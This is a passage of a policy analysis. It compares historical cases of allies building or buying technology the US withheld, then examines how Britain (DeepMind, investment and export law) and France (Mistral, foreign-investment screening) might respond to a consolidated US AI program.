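In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance called Unidata, which broke up two years later when France pulled out. Time magazine reported that France had given up its "chimera" after nearly nine years and agreed to merge CII with Honeywell Bull, the Paris subsidiary of another American company.

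### Rockets and satellite navigation

The United States led Intelsat, the international organization that ran the first commercial communications satellites, and supplied about half of its capital. In the early years, Intelsat spent more than 90 percent of its money in the United States. France and Germany designed their Symphonie satellites to compete with Intelsat, but their European rocket kept failing, so they needed an American one.

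A declassified memo in the US National Archives describes launch services as the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat, and advises against launching any country's communications satellite for a use that conflicted with Intelsat's objectives. It predicts that France would ask about Symphonie as soon as Canada got a launch. By the end of 1970, according to a State Department letter, American and European negotiators were discussing what the United States would do if two-thirds of Intelsat's members found a European system economically harmful.

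NASA launched France and Germany's two Symphonie satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA required that the satellites be used only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, not commercial service. France and Germany accepted because they had no other way to launch them.

By then, European governments had agreed to build Ariane. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, a former head of the French and European space agencies, says that Symphonie contributed to the decision. Airbus helps build the rocket and so has an interest in that account, but the dates are consistent with it. Ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, France paid the largest share, and the rocket first flew on 24 December 1979.

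Ariane became a commercial success. American companies were already buying launches on it before the Challenger disaster in 1986. NASA had planned to move nearly all American satellites onto the space shuttle, so it helped Ariane when the shuttle stopped carrying commercial ones after the disaster. In 2021 NASA launched the James Webb telescope on an Ariane. But SpaceX's reusable rockets made launches cheaper, and Ariane's replacement ran years late. In April 2024, fifty years after Symphonie, Europe again needed an American rocket to put a sovereign system into orbit, and it launched two of its Galileo navigation satellites with SpaceX, this time as an ordinary paying customer.

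Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is the only case here in which Washington had not refused its allies anything. GPS was free to all, but the US military ran it, had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could do so again. EU governments approved Galileo in March 2002. The Pentagon had already written to European defense ministers to object, mainly because Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS band. Because of that overlap, American forces could not have jammed an enemy's use of Galileo without also jamming their own GPS signals.

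The two sides settled in June 2004. Europe moved the signals, and both agreed on a common civilian signal, which is why an ordinary phone can now use both systems. The European Union got these terms about 18 months before its first test satellite flew. But private investors, who were supposed to pay for most of the deployment, withdrew in 2007. The public cost reached roughly €10 billion, and the first services began only in December 2016.

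### Japan's fighter aircraft

Japan was more dependent on the United States from the start. In the 1980s it planned to design its own fighter, but under American pressure it agreed to jointly develop a derivative of the F-16 instead. Congress then objected to sharing the flight-control software, so Japanese engineers wrote their own. The resulting F-2 cost far more than the F-16.

In the following decade Congress barred all foreign sales of the F-22, the best American fighter. Japan lobbied for it until 2009, when the Pentagon decided to end production. In 2011 Japan chose the F-35, which Washington was willing to sell, while also paying for a small stealth demonstrator that flew in 2016. In 2018 Lockheed Martin reportedly offered Japan a hybrid of the F-22 and F-35, which would have given it some of the technology Congress had withheld. Japan chose other partners instead, and since December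 2022 it has been developing a fighter with Britain and Italy. The three countries hope to bring it into service in 2035.

That would be 26 years after the refusal became final. Japan could take that long because it was buying modern American fighters in the meantime.

### Accepting dependence or a junior share

Britain stopped trying to build its entire nuclear force itself soon after proving that it could. It cancelled its own ballistic missile in 1960 and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt too, judging it a costly failure, and Britain was left with bombs that it would soon have no good way to deliver. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and secured Polaris, a submarine-launched missile already in American service.

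Britain would build the submarines and warheads, buy the missiles, and pay an extra five percent of their price toward development costs. It also assigned the force to NATO, with the same exception for supreme national interests that appeared in the 1964 order on France. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. Britain depends more heavily on the United States for Polaris's successor, Trident, because it draws the missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy in Georgia. A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not keep the missiles working over several years without American help.

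Kennedy offered de Gaulle terms similar to Britain's, and de Gaulle refused them in January 1963. Britain got a nuclear force for a small fraction of the development cost, while France got one it could maintain itself. The British deal also depended on Britain's earlier work, because Britain needed warheads to put on the American missiles.

The F-35 program is an example of a partnership that allies joined at the start, buying places in one of three tiers. Belfield, who proposes the program as a model for AI, notes that a partner's tier determined how much technology it received, whether it could bid for work, and when it got aircraft. Britain was the only partner in the top tier, paying about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined the second tier, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined the third.

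Britain, a top-tier partner in the F-35 program, threatened to leave in 2006 unless it got the technology to operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, but it settled for written assurances. Israel, which was outside the tiers, negotiated the right to fit its own electronics. Washington expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system, even though Turkey had put more than a billion dollars into the program and made hundreds of the aircraft's parts. Turkey is now developing its own fighter, whose prototypes fly on American engines.

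| Case | What Washington refused or controlled | What the ally did | Time and cost | Did cooperation reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb | Nuclear weapons information, from 1946 | Built atomic and hydrogen bombs | Under 6 years to a first test; reportedly near £100 million by 1951 | Yes, in 1958, after the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik |
| French nuclear force | Help with weapons, missiles and large computers | Built its own | Atomic test in 1960, hydrogen bomb in 1968; a heavy long-term charge on the defense budget | Partly and in secret, from 1970 |
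| Plan Calcul | Large computers for weapons work | Funded a national computer maker | Nearly 9 years of state money and orders | No; the company merged with an American subsidiary |
| Symphonie and Ariane | Launches for satellites competing with Intelsat | Accepted the limits on Symphonie, then built a rocket | About 6 years from approval to first flight; France paid most | Americans became customers |
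| Galileo | Control of GPS; nothing refused | Built a second system | Over 14 years; roughly €10 billion | Yes, in 2004, before any satellite flew |
| Japanese fighters | The F-22 | Bought the F-35, then joined Britain and Italy | From 2009 to a planned 2035; final cost unknown | Partly, with the F-35 sale and a reported hybrid offer |
| Polaris and Trident | Skybolt, cancelled in 1962 | Bought other American missiles | Under 6 years to a first patrol; 5 percent on the missile price | It never closed |
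| F-35 partners | Core software and upgrades | Paid for ranked shares | About $2 billion for Britain's place in development | It stayed open, except for Turkey |

### How well the cases fit AI

The table overstates how well building a rival would work for AI. Britain knew in 1947 that an atomic bomb would work, and it employed people who had helped to make one. It also didn't need the best bomb, since one that could destroy Moscow in 1960 was frightening even if the Americans had a lighter one. The standard rose once, with the hydrogen bomb, and that change alone delayed Britain by another five years. Being late mattered even less in navigation, because a good position fix was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 2004.

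The Plan Calcul is a less encouraging precedent for a rival program. By the time CII's engineers matched IBM's computers, IBM was moving on to better ones, and a bank choosing between the two had no reason to care how quickly the French computer had improved. AI models look more like computers than bombs in this respect. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in the same month that Europeans were falling back on GPT-5.5. If a rival program took six years to match the American models of 2026, as long as Ariane took to reach orbit, it would have little to sell by then.

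A fast follower can still succeed against a leader that keeps improving, as Japan did against IBM. Usselman's *Organizational Capabilities and the Emergence of the International Computer Industry* contrasts Britain's mixed record in imitating IBM with Japan's "spectacular success". Japan protected its home market and made IBM license its patents to Japanese firms as a condition of manufacturing there. Fujitsu and Hitachi later built machines that ran IBM's software, so customers could switch without replacing their software. General Electric and RCA also tried to compete with IBM and failed, though they were large American companies with no export ban to overcome, so CII's trouble was not unique to France.

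It also depended on IBM selling its products openly, so competitors could buy and study them. A consolidated US program that kept its best models in the United States would leave followers much less to copy. Today they can learn from laboratories' published research and open-weight models, and use the laboratories' model outputs for distillation. An ally could therefore follow Japan's example most easily before consolidation, and less easily with each year of secrecy afterward.

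The prospects of a sovereign AI model also depend heavily on who its customers are. The British and French governments were the only buyers of their bombs, so the bombs did not have to compete for customers. A model that served only defense ministries might survive on the same terms, if something well behind the frontier was good enough for them. A model sold to hospitals and manufacturers would have to compete with American ones, as CII had to compete with IBM. The Mitra 15 suggests a way to do this, since CII sold plenty of them in a market where it did not have to match IBM's largest machines.

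The choice of cases also skews the picture toward allies that built their own technology, as with Ariane and the British bomb. A decision to keep buying from the United States is easier to overlook because it produces nothing new and often isn't announced. An American intelligence estimate from about 1963, published by The Black Vault, a collection of declassified documents, judged that eight countries besides France could afford a nuclear force within ten years, and that only China had begun one. Not all eight were American allies, and intelligence agencies can miss secret programs. Still, Canada, West Germany, Italy and Japan all had strong industries, and none of them built a bomb. *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Lahti 2009) examines whether American protection explains such restraint, looking at US policy toward West Germany and Israel.

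In satellite navigation, the European Union rather than Washington shut Britain out, and Britain accepted it quietly. When Brexit meant losing access to Galileo's secure signal, Britain set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, but it dropped the idea in 2020.

France accounts for much of the table. It led on the nuclear force, the Plan Calcul and Ariane, and it pushed hard for Galileo. Those rows are good evidence that France pays for independence, but much weaker evidence of what Canada or South Korea would do. South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but it cancelled the order in January 1976 after the United States made clear that the whole alliance was at stake.

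## Britain: Google DeepMind in London and the case for a British alternative

Britain built its own nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then bought American missiles to carry them. In AI it would start from a weaker position, because its most important laboratory already belongs to an American company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a Google laboratory in California, to form Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. How much Britain could save from a US takeover depends on how much of this work is still in London.

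### What Google has in London

Google DeepMind is a division of Google with staff on both sides of the Atlantic. The British company inside it, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files public accounts. Its only share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, is owned by a British holding company that Alphabet, Google's American parent, controls. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists two directors, neither of them Hassabis.

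Other Alphabet companies employ the researchers who work for DeepMind Technologies, and charged it £1,012 million for staff in 2024, up from £826 million in 2023. It is unclear how many work in London. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees worldwide in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. Google's British arm had 7,029 employees in 2024, but that figure covers all of Google's business there.

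Ownership of the model weights is harder to establish. DeepMind sells its research at a profit to other companies in the group, which paid it £1,325 million in 2024. A customer that pays for contract research normally owns the results, so a Google company, most likely an American one, probably owns Gemini. DeepMind's accounts list no models among its assets, but they would not list one even if DeepMind owned it, because the company treats research as a running cost.

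DeepMind reported that it transferred intellectual property to another group company on 31 October 2019, but this doesn't settle the question either. A year earlier, DeepMind had announced such a transfer only in connection with Streams, an app for hospital doctors, and City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* also linked the 2019 transfer to the health business. The filings do not give the location of Gemini's weights. Google serves the model worldwide, so it probably keeps copies in several countries.

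The British company has very little compute. At the end of 2024 it owned furniture worth £176,000 and computers written down to zero. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heat that year, or about 0.85 megawatts on average, while a large AI data center draws hundreds of megawatts. Google opened a data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025, but no public evidence shows that it trains Gemini there. DeepMind's London researchers must do most of their large-scale work on machines that other Google companies run, many of them abroad.

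London's main asset is therefore its people, and Google has been moving some of the most important to California. In August 2026 it put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved there earlier in the year, in charge of its AI research and operations. Hassabis, who remains in London, gave up daily management to become chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, also moved to California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Google still calls London an important hub and has just opened a new office there, but most of the people who direct Gemini now work in California.

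### What British investment law could stop

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers call in a transaction for review and then block it, attach conditions or undo it. They can call it in only if they reasonably suspect that it could endanger national security, so harm to the economy alone is not enough.

Ministers' power would depend on how Washington took control. The Act covers foreign companies that do business in Britain, so if the US government, or a new company under its direction, bought more than 25 percent of Alphabet, ministers could call in the purchase for review. The buyer would probably also have to notify them in advance, because AI is one of 17 sectors in which the Act requires notification.

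Washington could avoid this by ordering Google to work under federal direction without acquiring Alphabet shares. The Act covers a person who gains "material influence" over a company's policy, but only if they gain it by acquiring a right or interest in the company. A contract that gave American officials a say in Google's research might qualify, but a legal order alone probably would not, because nobody would have acquired anything.

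The Act can also cover transfers within a corporate group. If Alphabet moved DeepMind's single share from the British holding company to an American one, ministers could review the move even though the ultimate owner stayed the same. In July 2025 the government announced plans to drop the duty to notify it of some internal reorganizations, but not its power to call them in for review. Ministers cannot review the 2014 sale to Google, because the Act applies only to transactions since 12 November 2020.

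The Act also covers assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets, even if they are held abroad, as long as someone uses them in connection with work in Britain. Gemini's weights probably meet that description. If Google licensed them to a US program, ministers could call in the license. In July 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The university was in Britain and still had the technology, but a British order to Google could arrive after the program had copied the weights in Oregon or Iowa.

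Google would have reason to take such an order seriously, because the maximum fine is 5 percent of worldwide turnover, about $20 billion for Alphabet. But it would then also face the threat of prosecution by the US government, and the Anthropic case suggests that an American company would obey the US government rather than Britain's.

Stopping a US program from taking DeepMind would be at least as hard politically as legally. All five deals that ministers blocked or unwound in 2022, the Act's first year in force, had Chinese buyers or buyers with Russian links. Ministers made the Chinese-owned firm Nexperia sell a chip factory in Newport, and approved an American company's purchase of it. To block the US program, a minister would have to find that American control endangered British security, even though Britain depends on American missiles and intelligence.

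A minister could not use the Act against what Google did in August, because promoting a manager in California and moving a London team's project to Mountain View are not acquisitions. Google could run down the laboratory this way over several years without making a transaction that British law covers.

### Export controls and an order to disobey

British export law covers technology as well as goods, including technology sent abroad electronically. Ministers could add the weights of advanced models, or the methods for training them, to the list of controlled items. The list currently has no general entry for either, and an open license already lets most technology with both civilian and military uses go to the United States.

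A new export control would apply only to what was still in Britain, so it could not recall weights already on American servers. It could stop researchers in London from sending new code and results to California, which would slow Google down if their work mattered to the next model. But it would also leave those researchers with little to do and give Google another reason to move them abroad, and they could take what they had learned with them without an export license.

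The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 is an older British law that fits the problem better. It lets a minister forbid companies in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British business. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop American firms' foreign subsidiaries and licensees from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher's government ordered four companies in Britain, some of them American-owned, to fulfil their contracts anyway. The US government penalized John Brown, the British firm that shipped turbines, but Reagan lifted the ban that November after other European governments also resisted it.

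A similar order could forbid Google's British companies to bar London staff from their work because of their nationality. But John Brown had turbines to ship, whereas a DeepMind researcher needs access to weights and computers that Google controls from California. Google could cut off that access without involving its British companies.

### Buying DeepMind

Buying DeepMind would be the simplest way for Britain to keep it, but the company that files its accounts is not worth much as an AI laboratory. At the end of 2024 the company had assets of £687 million, nearly all of it money owed by other Alphabet companies (£459 million) and the British tax authorities (£212 million). A government that bought its single share would get no employees and probably no models.

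A useful purchase would have to include the London research teams, a copy of the Gemini weights with the right to develop them, and several years of access to Google's computers. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, and the price would be much higher now. David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and in 2026 investors valued it at $5.1 billion before it had a product, according to CzechCrunch's *Nový evropský AI rekord*. The company had Silver, a small team and an idea, but none of Google's models.

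Google would also have to agree to sell, and a consolidated program would have strong reasons to forbid it. Parliament could nationalize the British company by passing a law, and it can act quickly. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and gave ministers control of the Chinese-owned steelworks at Scunthorpe that day. The furnaces there could not leave the country, but researchers can resign and Google can cut off their access to its systems. A compulsory purchase might leave Britain with little more than offices in King's Cross and a trade dispute with the United States.

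A purchase negotiated before any merger is more plausible. Google might license a recent model to a British operator if this helped it keep its London staff and government customers. The copy would soon be outdated, and Britain would need its own compute and researchers to improve it, but the US government could not switch it off.

### If the program wants American citizens

If Washington merged the laboratories and limited work on the best models to US citizens with security clearances, the restriction would be normal for secret defense work. Foreigners with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorization, but only up to the Secret level. Lutnick's June order also based its restrictions on nationality, though he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later.

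Google would first have to apply the rule in London, where doing so might break the law. The Equality Act 2010 bans employers from discriminating by nationality. British defense firms have struggled for years with American arms rules that make them screen staff by nationality. The Act has an exception for national security, and Google would have to persuade an employment tribunal that an American security rule fell under it. A researcher who won her case would get compensation, but a British tribunal could not order the US program to let her back in.

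Some of the staff would move to California. Moving would not satisfy the citizenship rule, since a foreigner usually has to live in the United States as a permanent resident for five years before applying. The program would need to grant exceptions, and it would presumably grant them to the few dozen people it most needed. Britain would lose their taxes, their students and the companies they might have founded. Some might later return with what they had learned, but secrecy rules would limit what they could use.

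Other staff might stay in London under a ring-fenced partnership. The two governments would agree that British vetting was good enough, and the staff would work on part of the program at a secure site there. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, provides a precedent in the opposite direction. Its large American subsidiary does secret work for the Pentagon. American citizens run the subsidiary under a special agreement that keeps the British parent out of the most sensitive projects but lets it collect the profits.

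Under such a deal, Britain would keep the jobs and much of the expertise, and some British officials would learn what the program was doing, but Britain would not necessarily get the model weights. The American side could let London staff use a model remotely, one component at a time, and end the arrangement by closing their accounts. DeepMind recruits from all over the world, so a deal that covered only British citizens would exclude many people who now work in London. Their colleagues could no longer discuss the most important work with them, which would damage a laboratory that depends on people talking to each other.

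The remaining staff would leave Google. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had barred some British employees from joining a competitor for up to a year. English courts enforce such restrictions only if they are reasonable, and an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract normally cannot enforce them. The government could also pass a law voiding these restrictions for anyone shut out by a foreign order, which would be cheap and useful. Staff would still have to protect Google's trade secrets.

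Britain keeps the most in this last case, but only if the people who leave have somewhere to work. Several DeepMind veterans have already chosen London companies. Simon Bouton, who ran its operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, and Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh are building Ineffable with Silver. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which also hire in London, would be part of the American program and have to apply the same rule. Researchers who wanted to keep working on the largest models might then have to choose between a British employer with too little compute and one in Paris, the Gulf or China.

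### What Britain is paying for

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and gaining leverage, and ruled out going it alone. According to a press release from her department, DSIT, titled *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the government would back a few British strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out". The press release also gave the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, as an example of British influence. Two months later the US government ended Britain's access to a model whose safeguards the institute had helped to test.

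The Sovereign AI Unit runs the £500 million fund that buys stakes in British AI companies. Its second direct investment was in Ineffable. American funds led Ineffable's $1.1 billion round, and Nvidia and Google also took part. According to Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner*, the fund has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded in 2021. Isomorphic belongs to the Alphabet group, so a US takeover of Alphabet could bring a company backed by Britain's sovereign AI fund under American direction. The fund could guard against this by demanding a veto over changes of control, or a license to the technology if control changed. It isn't publicly known whether it has.

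A planned Fundamental AI Research Lab will get up to £40 million over six years, plus time on public computers worth tens of millions of pounds. It will study basic weaknesses of current models, such as invented facts and unreliable memory. The research is useful, and ministers hope it will lead to British breakthroughs, but Capacity's headline, *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026), is an overstatement. Raia Hadsell, a vice president at Google DeepMind, chairs the panel that judges the applications. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, has a broader AI strategy worth £1.6 billion over four years.

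| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental AI Research Lab | Up to £40 million, plus computing time | Six years |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Whole fund |
| UK Research and Innovation's AI strategy | £1.6 billion | Four years |
| OpenAI's London staff | £258 million | 2025 |
| DeepMind's staff | £1,012 million | 2024 |
| OpenAI worldwide | About $34 billion | 2025 |
| Google's capital spending | Up to $205 billion | 2026 |

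*Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reports that OpenAI's London company had an average of only 110 staff in 2025 and paid them mostly in shares. At 2025 rates, the new lab's entire budget would cover their pay for eight weeks. The strategy's £400 million a year is about two-fifths of DeepMind's staff bill, and it has to support AI research across the country's universities and laboratories.

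At about $1.33 to the pound, the whole Sovereign AI Fund would cover a little more than one day of Google's capital spending. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of Google's money goes on data centers for its customers rather than on training new models. The staff bills are a fairer comparison, but they also show that Britain is funding far less than one frontier laboratory. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* gives a larger sum, £1.1 billion, but this may overlap with the others, so adding them together would be misleading.

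Private money hasn't filled the gap in computing. Shehadi (2026) reported in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that OpenAI shelved a British data center in April because of energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. In the same month, news broke that Anthropic would open London offices for 800 people and that OpenAI would double its staff of 200 there. American companies are more interested in hiring British researchers than in running data centers in Britain.

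### The case for a British alternative

The argument for building a British alternative rests mainly on the fear that foreign AI could be switched off. George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for AI research, made this argument in an October interview with *The Guardian*, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a month earlier a founder of GOV.UK, the government's website, had warned that Britain was becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign companies.

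The British government already uses AI for many tasks. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that officials use it to summarise ministers' briefings and draft emails, and that text from a language model has ended up in an act of Parliament. All of the models he describes come from the United States or China. Losing them for 18 days would be a nuisance for most departments. If the loss were permanent, the government would have to rebuild services around weaker models, probably without the staff who used to do the work.

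Britain could reduce most of this exposure without building its own frontier model. A department that summarises documents could run an open-weight model on computers in Britain, and no foreign government could turn it off. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, asked for "operational control" of the AI behind public services, which is much cheaper than making the best model. He runs an AI company and would benefit from the spending, but the distinction between controlling AI and making the best model is sound.

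Cyberdefense is the difficult exception, because a defender with last year's open model may be badly outmatched. In November an attack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. To defend itself, Britain would need either access to the American program or a laboratory close to the frontier, and nothing it now funds is meant to become one. Ineffable comes nearest in ambition, but Silver wants its AI to learn from simulations rather than human text, so even if he succeeds, it may not replace the models that Britain would lose.

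A modest British effort could still be worth its cost because it would help DeepMind's London staff in a negotiation. Washington would find it easier to refuse them decent terms if they had nowhere else to go. If a funded laboratory could hire two hundred of them on the day of a merger, Google and the program would have a reason to offer those terms.

### Access that rests on goodwill

Britain has so far put more effort into getting access to American-owned AI than into building an alternative. In December 2025 it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind, which promised British scientists priority access to several research models, including AlphaGenome for studying DNA and AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*). DeepMind also said it would open an automated materials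 laboratory in Britain in 2026 and do more safety research with the AI Security Institute. The announcement gave no sums and made no promise about what would happen if the US government objected.

The materials laboratory is the most durable part, since robots and samples in Britain would stay there. But DeepMind planned to build it around Gemini, so without American permission the laboratory couldn't operate until it had new software. Priority access only means that Britain gets access before others, and Washington could cut off access altogether.

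The institute's own access is voluntary too. Developers let it test their models because they value its expertise and good opinion, but British law does not require them to. In September Reuters cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Anthropic was then still an independent company with a growing London office. A US program might test its models only at home. But experienced testers are scarce, so it might also want the institute's help, and Britain could ask for access to the models in return.

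Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished Kendall's department, but he gave AI its own minister in the cabinet. On 22 September he announced a defense partnership under which a British military AI taskforce would work with the Pentagon's AI office. The partnership is the best recent sign that Washington would treat Britain differently from other allies. But it concerns military systems that the two countries' forces can use together, and would not help a hospital that had lost access to its AI model.

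### Burnham's pact

At the United Nations on the same day, Burnham promised to put AI at the center of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Stanciuc wrote in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham was pitching Britain as an honest broker. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before writing its own AI law.

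Burnham gave MPs more detail on 30 November. His four principles are human control of AI, openness about what laboratories discover, independent checks on how developers manage risk, and getting the most benefit from the technology. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the leaders, and adds that it would call for incident reports. Burnham also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it.

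Much of the plan is still vague. Burnham and his staff were working on the principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek site enikos.gr summarised on 4 December. Officials said Britain would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement between governments would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

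The timetable is also awkward. Burnham takes over from Trump at a summit in Miami this month, negotiators will settle the outline by about March, and leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham told MPs that this would be too late to agree on safeguards.

A consolidated US program would undermine the first stage, which relies on companies agreeing to common standards and outside checks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis both took Burnham's calls before the hearing. If Washington merged their laboratories, they could no longer agree to an inspection without its permission, and Burnham would have to ask the president to open a national security project to foreign inspectors. Although one government is in principle easier to deal with than five companies, the US government has opposed international rules on AI even while the companies were private.

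The pact could still help Britain if the United States committed to independent checks before a merger, since that would give the AI Security Institute a claim to go on testing the merged program's models. Britain would need that commitment in writing from the US government, preferably from Congress, because a new law overrode an earlier president's promises on atomic research.

### The likeliest partner and the most exposed ally

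Britain would probably get better terms than other allies. It already shares intelligence and nuclear secrets with the United States, and the two countries have a system for recognising each other's security vetting. Britain also has a respected testing institute, and London has researchers whom Google would not want to lose. An American official who wanted to include just one ally would probably choose Britain.

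The past year has been less encouraging. Washington suspended a broader technology agreement with Britain in December 2025, days after the DeepMind partnership, reportedly over unrelated trade complaints. Six months later it refused an exemption from the model ban. Both decisions denied general access, while the September agreement covered defense. A special deal would probably follow the same pattern, admitting cleared British staff and military users to the program and leaving everyone else to wait for whatever Washington chose to sell.

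Britain also has more to lose than most allies. If they were left out of an American program, France would still have Mistral, and Japan and South Korea would still have their factories. Britain would lose access to the models and control of its leading laboratory at the same time, and it would lose the London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI too. Because it is outside the European Union, it has no automatic share in European computing projects.

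This exposure makes a deal more likely but good terms harder to get. A government that fears losing everything will accept a ring-fenced laboratory with revocable access and present it as a partnership. To do better, Burnham would have to use British consent as leverage while Google still wants something from London. He could offer quick security clearance for any reorganization in return for a copy of a recent model that runs in Britain, guaranteed testing rights for the AI Security Institute, and freedom for staff to join British companies. Google could agree to most of these terms today, but once a merger was under way it would need Washington's permission. By November 2027, it may also have moved away more of the staff who give London a claim to these concessions.

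## France and the European Union: Mistral and joint European projects

France would negotiate with a consolidated US program from a better position than Britain, because Mistral has no American parent. Google can move DeepMind's work to California without British approval, whereas an American buyer would need Mistral's shareholders to sell and the French economy minister to approve the sale. But Mistral is much smaller than Google DeepMind and depends on American chips, so it could fall behind even if it remained French.

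### Who owns Mistral

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, founded the company in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the shares and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML also planned to use Mistral's models in its products, which gives it a commercial reason to keep Mistral independent.

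Mistral's American shareholders include Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Microsoft made a small investment in 2024. The French state owns some shares through its investment bank, Bpifrance. Mistral would have struggled to raise as much in Europe alone. European pension funds put 0.018 percent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 percent for American funds, according to *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute.

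None of these investors is known to have the power to sell the company. Mistral's shares are not publicly traded, so a hostile buyer cannot accumulate them on the market, and French law lets a company of its type require approval for any share transfer. Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral was not for sale and that he planned to take it public instead. A listing would raise money but also make the shares easier for outsiders to buy.

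### How France would treat an American bid

A foreign buyer needs the French economy minister's authorization to take control of a company in a sensitive sector. An investor from outside Europe also needs authorization to exceed 25 percent of the voting rights, or 10 percent if the company is listed. These rules cover AI research meant for sensitive uses such as defense. They probably cover Mistral's work, since the company has an agreement to supply the French armed forces ministry.

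The minister has 30 working days for a first review and 45 more for a full one. The minister can refuse the purchase or attach conditions such as keeping research in France. A purchase made without authorization is void, and the fine can reach twice the sum invested.

France has used these powers against American buyers, most firmly when the target was a military supplier, as Mistral now is. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment. In 2023 it stopped Flowserve from buying Segault, whose valves go into French nuclear submarines. But in 2014 it let General Electric buy most of Alstom's energy business after bargaining over the terms, and in 2024 the state-owned utility EDF bought back the part that makes turbines for nuclear plants.

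A refusal can also cost the owners money. Teledyne first offered about €510 million for Photonis, but the European fund that eventually bought it paid about €370 million. If France blocked a high American offer for Mistral, the company's investors would expect someone in Europe to supply the capital instead.

EU law adds pressure but leaves the decision to France. Under the 2019 screening regulation, France would have to notify the European Commission and the other member states of its review. They could comment, and the Commission could issue an opinion, but neither could approve or block the deal. The regulation names AI as a technology to consider and lets governments take into account whether a foreign state controls the buyer. A consolidated program owned by the US government would count as state-controlled much more clearly than Google or Microsoft does today.

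In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on stricter investment screening rules that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in AI, including purchases by foreign companies through their European subsidiaries. Governments would have 18 months to apply the rules once they are in force, so the rules could not bind them before mid-2027. They would matter less for Mistral, which France already protects, than for AI companies in countries with weaker screening.

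A French minister would probably refuse a bid from the program for Mistral. The reaction to the June order came from across French politics, and whoever wins the 2027 presidential election would find it hard to defend selling the country's best-known AI company to the government that issued the order.

### What Washington could do from outside

Washington could weaken Mistral without buying it, most simply by hiring its staff. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an American AI company led by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. It paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing to build leading models.

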